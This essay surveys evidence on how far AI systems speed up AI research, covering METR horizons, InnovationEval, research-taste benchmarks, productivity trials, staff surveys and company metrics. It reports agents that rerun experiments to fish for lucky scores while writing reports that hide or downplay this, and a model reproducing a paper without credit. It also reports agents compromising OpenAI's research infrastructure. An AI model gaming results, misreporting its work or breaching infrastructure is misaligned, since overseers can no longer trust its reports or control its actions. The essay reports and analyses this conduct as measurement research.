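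An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

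Nguyen and Fithian argue that human time is an uneven guide to how hard a task is for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems and found that it hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version of the curve also better predicted results on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

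They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if equal multiples of human time can represent very different gains in ability, a steady doubling time does not establish that AI systems are improving at a steady rate. Tasks that take weeks could include another flat stretch or a steep one, and there is still little data on them.

Companies can also train their models specifically for published tasks. The essay *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version of the set had just six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, without making the model much better at AI research. Later, larger sets make this harder, but the longest tasks are always the fewest, and they have the most influence on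 the newest models' scores.

### Discovering a training technique

Most of METR's tasks come with a predefined goal. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test agents on a whole research project, from having an idea to writing up the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which agents had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the agents' work with a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

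Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised chip for about four months. Neither had been trained on the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI cut off their internet access so that they could not look it up. Each model's method had to beat a strong existing one. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that the new method achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that reached 51.5 would get 15%.

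That 15% was the best result. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% once Owen and Bye compared methods after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement. Even that part seems to have come from copying techniques the model already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

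Both agents nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Anyone using these agents for research would have had to check every result.

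Epoch AI also ran the task with models that had some knowledge of the answer. By the time the evaluation was ready to publish, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a further test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the low scores can't be due only to a lack of ideas, and the agents also had trouble making a known idea work.

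Journals and conferences publish the ideas that worked, and many capable researchers with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO would probably also have failed to match it, so the 15% does not mean that AI is 15% as good as a human researcher. Testing a group of human researchers under the same conditions would make the figure easier to interpret. The result also comes from only two models and one paper, and that paper is already little use for testing newer models, because their training data may include it. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise, and each round will need research too recent to be in the training data of any model tested.

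### Judging research ideas

An agent that could carry out any experiment would still need somebody to choose good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement by giving models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which is better. No program can mark the answers, so the benchmark uses the opinions of experienced safety researchers, who often disagree.

Much of the work therefore went into finding cases where the researchers' opinions were reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it reached 68% for judgements they were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points,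 which left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this score is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, though they are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

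However, the details suggest that the models' standard may be different from the researchers', as well as less reliable. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those are among the same 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. That fault might be fairly easy to correct, and they expect future models could close the gap.

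TASTE is also limited by what its judges notice, because a model that disagreed with the researchers after seeing something they missed would lose marks. *IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the models' ideas with what researchers did next. Six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, which the benchmark compared with papers published in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

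Expert reviewers' ratings gave little support to the possibility that the models had found good ideas that people overlooked. The reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a finished paper describes a plan that its authors have already tried. But the two benchmarks use quite different methods and both show a weakness in judgement, which fits the poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

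### From test scores to everyday research

All these scores measure what AI systems could do. Whether a company gains by giving them such tasks depends partly on how long it takes to check their work. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take a researcher two hours, and the researcher has to redo the failures from scratch. If checking takes half an hour per task, the researcher spends an average of an hour and a half on each one, which saves a quarter of the time. If checking takes an hour, the agent saves no time. Misleading reports like those in InnovationEval make checking take longer.

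The tests can also underestimate what AI contributes, because the agents in them mostly work alone. An employee working with an agent can stop it after ten minutes if it has misunderstood the request, or come up with the idea and leave the agent to write the code. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result as an independent inventor is weak evidence about its value to a researcher who already knows what to build.

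Scores also depend on the test set-up. To run a model as an agent, METR has to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. METR tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability and checks that the limit on the model's text was high enough. A poor choice at any of these steps could make a capable model look weak. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR cannot test every notable release.

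The biggest difference between these tests and ordinary work is that the test tasks are tidier. The instructions for METR's standard tasks tell the agent everything it needs to know, while real projects depend on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and other people. METR found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code that passes every automatic test can still need a lot of repair before anyone would want to use it.

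Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the difference by converting models' scores on that index into METR horizons at 80% success and comparing them with horizons that OpenAI and Google had calculated from work inside the companies. The converted estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because one side is an extrapolation and the two sides cover different kinds of task. Naam also considers the objection that employees may ask agents for things that turn out to be impossible. Still, only a very large error could explain the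 whole gap, and a horizon of a working week does not mean that a model can do a week of an employee's job.

Longer horizons will make this problem worse. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would go from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. METR points out in its January note that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, whereas the tasks in its set are self-contained. There is also no agreed collection of months-long tasks to sample from, so two reasonable selections of tasks could produce quite different trends.

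## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

Tests of agents working alone leave out the people who direct the agents and check their work. An experimenter can measure how much AI speeds those people up by having them do some tasks with AI and some without, then comparing the times. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with software developers, not AI researchers, using models that are now far out of date. The trial still matters because it also tested whether people could tell how much AI was helping them.

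### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Because the jobs were listed first, using AI couldn't inflate the results by making code longer or splitting one job into several, as it can in studies that count lines of code or code changes.

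The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the tasks in the AI group being slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts.

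The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. That estimate implies they were working 1.25 times as fast as usual, when their actual speed was 0.84 times the usual. Outside experts were further off. The 34 experts in economics predicted a time saving of 39%, and the 54 in machine learning predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each job would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without, so they could generally tell which jobs would be long and were wrong mainly about AI's effect.

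Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten knowledge that it lacked. The evidence was unclear for another possible cause, that some developers found working with AI less effort. That could also help explain why they thought it was faster.

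The slowdown itself is weak evidence about AI research today. Models have improved greatly since then, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that small new projects might see large gains. Code that a researcher wrote last week for one experiment is often closer to that kind of project than to a ten-year-old codebase with a million lines. The error in the developers' own estimates is harder to dismiss, because they made it after many hours of using the tools.

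### Why a second trial became unreliable

METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

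METR thinks the true savings were larger, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks by hand. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

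For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will tend to find a saving of only 21%. If the developer withholds all five, it will tend to find none. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because people are least willing to do a task by hand when AI would save them the most time.

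Agents made it harder to record how long tasks took. Developers would start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finished, so it was unclear how many hours to count. Some developers also produced work of a different quality when they used AI, for instance with more tests or documentation.

METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase in speed since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes slightly further and suggests that recent models cause "material acceleration". The measured times alone do not establish this, so the conclusion also depends on METR's conversations with participants and on the likely direction of the bias. Both seem good reasons to believe that AI was by then saving developers some time.

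*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the trial data and estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' expectations were therefore somewhat informative, which gives some further support to METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average speedup. But 12% is modest for tasks on which developers expected a large benefit.

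METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for a short, intensive experiment, so that developers would accept working without AI. It could give everyone the same set of tasks, which would stop them from withholding any, but the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work. Or it could randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer used AI for everything or for nothing. That would also deal with withheld tasks, but it would probably put off even more of the keenest AI users, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect. Any design that has people work without AI also becomes more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay for the extra hours the work takes without AI.

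### Comparing people, AI and both together

METR's two trials compared people with and without access to AI, so the trials could not show whether the AI would have done as well alone. Chan and colleagues therefore propose giving the same research tasks to three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The experimenters would decide in advance how the people and the AI work together, for example whether people can review the AI's output, suggest a different approach or take over part of the task.

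Imagine that each group has a week to reproduce as many published experiments as it can, and that the experimenters repeat the contest a year later with a newer model:

| Experiments reproduced | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Second year | 4 | 12 | 12 |

In the first year, people with AI reproduce more than twice as many experiments as people alone, which is the kind of gain METR's trials were designed to measure. They also do better than AI alone, so people still contribute. In the second year, people with AI reproduce three times as many experiments as people alone, so AI has become more useful by that comparison. But they no longer do better than AI alone, which suggests that a company could hand this kind of task over to AI entirely. A trial without an AI-only group would not have shown this change.

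The same results could be relevant to oversight. If the people mostly reviewed the AI's work, their contribution in the first year shows that review was still catching mistakes or improving results. If they and the AI mostly worked on separate experiments, the difference isn't evidence about review. Even a result like the second year's would not show that review was unnecessary, because a count of reproduced experiments could miss rare but serious errors.

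Running the contest on both safety research and capabilities research would show whether AI helps one more than the other. The main obstacle is cost, since skilled researchers are expensive and all three groups need matching tasks. Where an expert baseline already exists, adding a group of AI systems costs very little. Results from different years are also hard to compare, because each new set of human participants may be more or less skilled than the last. Companies may also be reluctant to publish their results. Chan and colleagues point out that a large advantage for people with AI could undermine the marketing of agents, and that a win for AI alone could alarm the public.

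### What staff at AI companies report

A survey is much easier to run than a trial because nobody has to give up their tools and a company can ask hundreds of people at once. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude for 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. A later survey covered fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, whose median answer was that their productivity had doubled. The mean was above 3x, so a few people must have given very high answers. In April 2026, staff estimated the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about 4x.

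The highest figure comes from informal Slack polls in October 2026, when METR was preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12 times (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), which, taken literally, would mean finishing a month's work in under two days. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

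These answers rose from 1.5 times to 12 times in 14 months, and better models are surely part of the reason. But Anthropic put different questions to different groups of people, so nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from the models. Redwood Research objected that the fourfold answer for Mythos Preview did not clearly correspond to any definition of a speedup. Redwood added that if Anthropic thought its overall progress would double only once staff reported a gain of about 40 times, it should explain this. Even an accurate answer about personal speed would overstate how much the company's progress sped up, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power.

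In September 2026, OpenAI was more cautious, describing a widespread impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" without giving a number. Staff also said that agents are especially good at sorting out problems with research infrastructure. This report is easier to check than a multiplier because it is more specific. For example, several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments had seen attendance fall.

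### The February 2026 survey at Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

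METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support that conclusion. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would all have had to choose it, though a 45% chance would be alarming.

The survey's wording may also have led people to give low answers. According to its title and first line, Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same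 way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic then wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one participant had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR's more basic criticism was that the survey asked about full replacement, even though AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still set the direction of research.

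METR did agree that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, more respondents, either a "very unlikely" option below 1% or a free choice of percentage, and a description of how long each person had used the model.

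The survey for Mythos Preview was about as small. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four thought it could after three months of work on its scaffolding (METR, 2026). This is hard to compare with the Opus 4.6 survey, because the result of that survey depends on which answers are used. Five of 16 people initially rated the weaker model's chances at 50% or more, a larger share than four of 18, but nobody did in the answers Anthropic finally counted.

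### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Even a neutral question, such as "How much faster does AI make you?", can be ambiguous. It could refer to the tasks people would have done without AI or to the tasks they do now. The second reading usually gives a higher answer because people take on more of the work that AI does quickly.

In an example from METR (2026), an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work without AI, and the other four using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The same week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic could truthfully report a speedup of 3.9 times. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website, and having one may make the week's work only slightly more valuable.

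This sort of work is common. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 27% of the work done with Claude was tasks that staff would not otherwise have done. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, and that with AI they now test far more. Some of those experiments may prove important, but the hours AI saved on them are a poor measure of their importance.

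Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. Respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, mostly outside the leading AI companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions METR used. In one, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. In the third, it asked what fraction of the value respondents would have produced without AI.

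METR designed the first and third versions to be equivalent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that, without AI, they would have produced half as much value in that month. But the answers differed noticeably. People seem to have only a rough sense of how much AI helps them, and changing the wording can shift the result as much as a new model might.

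METR also looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

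### Who answers, and when

Enthusiasm for AI can bias surveys and trials in opposite directions. In METR's second trial, the most enthusiastic users were the most likely to stay away, which lowered the measured benefit. In a voluntary survey, they may be the most likely to reply. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. Random sampling within a company, with reminders for people who don't reply, would reduce this bias in surveys.

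METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate. It could instead have made them too sceptical, or they may have had different work to do.

A company that wants to survey users about a new model before release has to ask people who have used it for only a few weeks. They may be excited by its novelty or may not yet have learned to use it well. METR especially doubted that such people could judge what the model might do with better tools. But inexperience does not fully explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial, because developers showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who already knew it slowed down by a similar amount.

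People who have used agents every day for a year also have trouble estimating the speedup, because they have fewer and fewer recent examples of how long the work takes by hand. Respondents to the 2026 survey estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but a year of hindsight had not clearly brought estimates closer to the measured effect.

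There is too little evidence to correct every survey result for overconfidence by subtracting a standard amount. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points compared with the change that METR measured. To METR's knowledge, this is the only study that has measured both the perceived and the actual change in the same quantity for the same people. The error could be larger or smaller for AI researchers who work with much better models.

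### What a repeated survey can show

Surveys can still reveal changes if the bias stays roughly the same. Suppose staff always overstate their gains by half. If the true gain rises from 1.2 to 1.8 times, their answers rise from 1.8 to 2.7. Both answers are too high, but the 50% increase between them is correct. This only works if the survey uses the same questions each time and, ideally, the same people. The comparison would fail if people became more enthusiastic as the models improved, or if they filled more of their time with work they would once have skipped. Because of the second problem, asking about value is better than asking about speed.

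Surveying the same people again also helps check their judgement. In METR's survey, the median respondent put the gain in value at 2x in March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. If the same people report 5x in March 2027, either AI has improved faster than they expected or their standards have shifted, and METR can ask them for examples. METR also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, since they may have a better view of what a team delivers than the people doing the work.

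The number of respondents matters most for questions about rare opinions. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks that a model could replace a researcher, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still think so, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 130 thinks so, the limit falls to about 2%.

The comparison that Chan and colleagues want between safety teams and teams that train new models may be the most useful result. If both teams exaggerate the speedup to a similar extent, a large difference between their figures would still be informative, even if neither figure is accurate. Comparisons between companies would be informative for the same reason, provided that they use the same questions. The same survey could include questions about AI's part in major decisions, though these bear on oversight more than on speed.

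People would be less likely to answer survey questions carelessly if their answers had real consequences. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and partly because most of the benefit goes to the employer. It suggests asking participants to name their price and then, with a known probability, actually taking away their AI tools for a month. A company that did this could also compare the output of those who lost their tools with that of their colleagues, and see how far the survey answers were from the measured difference.

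## Company records of code, agents and experiments

Companies can also look for AI's effects in the records that researchers and agents leave, such as code changes and lists of experiments. These records cover real projects, and nobody has to remember how long a task takes by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented such figures in June 2026, and the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added more in September. OpenAI published its own figures in the September account of its research and in a follow-up on 18 November.

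Most of the figures count activity, which can increase without any more useful research getting done. OpenAI concedes that the amount of code is easy to collect but hard to interpret. It thinks that success rates on researchers' tasks could tell more, though they are complicated to develop and check. The figures also measure quite different things:

| Measure | Company and date | Figure | What the figure means |
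|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Code per engineer | Anthropic, April–June 2026 | 8 times | Lines merged per day, compared with 2024 |
| Agent running time | OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour agent workdays per workday of human labour |
| Agent running time | OpenAI, October 2026 | 5.7 | Eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day |
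| Task success | OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | Share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish without human intervention |
| Session success | Anthropic, May 2026 | 76% | Share of the most open-ended Claude Code sessions that succeed without corrections |
| AI-led work | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research and development, weighted by human working time, in which Claude does most of a task from a broad request |

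### The share of code that AI writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because the code not attributed to Claude includes some that other software generated automatically.

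The figure is less informative about research because it leaves out experimental code. Code that a researcher writes to test one idea may never go into production, so AI could transform this work without changing the published share.

The share is also a poor measure of how much more code there is. If people keep writing the same amount by hand and AI adds to it, an AI share of a makes the total 1/(1 − a) times the human amount, which is five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. But if AI replaces what people used to write, the share can reach 90% while the total stays the same. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even at a 90% share, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets them easily produce a lot of low-value code.

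If Claude wrote 80% of the code and output per engineer was eight times as large as in 2024, the remaining 20% was 1.6 times everything a typical engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. If Claude's true share was 90%, the remainder was still 0.8 times the 2024 total. It seems unlikely that engineers were typing as much as before, since Anthropic describes them as directing and reviewing Claude's work. Untraced AI code and automatically generated code probably make up a good part of the remainder.

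### Code per engineer

Kwa started from this eightfold rise when estimating that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Anthropic compares current output with 2021–2025 in one passage and with 2024 in another. Output was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the increase should be slightly smaller when measured against the longer period. For example, if output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the old level, 8 times the 2024 level would be about 7.3 times the five-year average. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, but a company that reports the figure regularly would need to keep the same baseline.

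Anthropic states that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Code output is also growing quickly outside the leading AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Commits and merged lines are different units, but this growth shows that a large increase in code does not reliably indicate faster AI research.

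The new code also includes product work that is valuable but does little for research. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

An average per person also depends on who counts as a contributor. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that engineering or coding makes up more than a quarter of what staff in its business departments do with Codex, the company's agent. If such staff start merging occasional code changes, a company's total output rises, but its average per contributor may fall.

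OpenAI has found that its researchers contribute code faster too, and in November it included lines of code changed among its measures of research output. This measure differs from lines merged per engineer. An agent that reorganises a large file can change thousands of lines without changing what the program does.

In an outside analysis of Codex's own code, Epoch AI tries to estimate the amount of work done more closely. For each accepted set of changes, it asks three AI models how long an experienced engineer, working alone without AI, would need to reproduce the net result. On a small but growing fraction of the days that people contributed, their output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This method ignores false starts that never reached the final version, and padding a program with unnecessary lines should affect it less than it affects a simple line count. However,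 it depends on the models' estimates, and it measures work on a product. Some changes that would take 24 hours by hand may also be ones that nobody would have spent that long on, like the academic's website in METR's example.

### Agent running time

As of mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or almost 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time. The October average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is slightly less than the six workdays that two agents would total by running day and night.

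The figures of 3.1 and 5.7 may not be exactly comparable, because one is per workday of human labour and the other is per researcher. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its data cover most but not all agent use, because staff keep changing their tools.

An agent that works for 16 hours without making progress adds two workdays to the total running time, while one that solves the same problem in an hour adds an eighth of a workday. A better model could therefore reduce running time while getting more done. Running time also increases if a researcher sets five agents on the same bug and keeps the first solution that works. In October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents at once. OpenAI's September figures on simultaneous use include subagents,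 which other agents start, so a single request can bring a researcher to four or more.

Running time is a poor guide to the value of a result, as one of Anthropic's projects illustrates. In April 2026 the company reported giving agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those in Anthropic's products. OpenAI's measure would count those 800 hours as 100 agent workdays whether or not the result transferred.

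Companies also measure agent use by counting the tokens that agents produce, which are typically short words or parts of words. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson calculated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. A model that reasons longer before answering uses more tokens for the same task. Company-wide adoption also explains some of the growth, since the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

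### Experiments per researcher

The number of experiments run is a more direct measure of research than the number of agent hours. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly. The additional computing power could have let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

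The count would also rise if people ran smaller experiments or split one large comparison into ten separate runs. Agents make both more likely because they reduce the effort of setting up each run. Some of the extra runs may be useful, such as a small test that rules out a bad idea early. Others may come from repeating an experiment until it gets a good score by chance, as the agents in InnovationEval did.

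Dividing by active experimenters can also make the average fall when the company runs more experiments. Suppose ten people each run ten experiments a month, and agents then make it easy for another ten people to run four each. The total rises from 100 to 140, but the average per active experimenter falls from ten to seven. If occasional experimenters stop, the average rises even though the company runs fewer experiments. Publishing the total alongside the average would reveal either change.

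The events of August also show why the content of the experiments matters. Experiments per experimenter reached a record that month, even though OpenAI had restricted work on Astra, one of its most capable models. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

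Companies could make the count more useful by also reporting how much computing power the experiments used and what they were for. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs meant to test improvements in safety and security. Somebody who wants to know how fast capabilities are advancing would need to count these runs separately.

### What researchers delegate

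OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research and found that every category grew between January and August 2026. An activity's share of the total can therefore fall even as agents do more of it.

Agents could make every major decision about the direction of research and still spend only a tiny share of their tokens on high-level planning. A decision to stop one project and double the computing power for another takes only a few sentences, while the code that follows may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still make these decisions is therefore better evidence that they remain in charge than the very small share of tokens that went to planning.

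Tracing particular ideas to their source would test this more directly. For the November report, OpenAI interviewed staff about where the ideas behind its recent models came from. According to The Rundown AI, the staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement. A few interviews cannot establish how much agents contributed, but if a company traced a fixed sample of ideas for every new model, a shift from people to AI would be easy to see.

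A fall in requests for help can also be informative. OpenAI tracked daily new posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. The number fell, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another human-run channel. One team stopped holding its help sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Agents can't distort this measure by writing longer code, but posts would also decline if the infrastructure became more reliable or researchers started asking colleagues privately.

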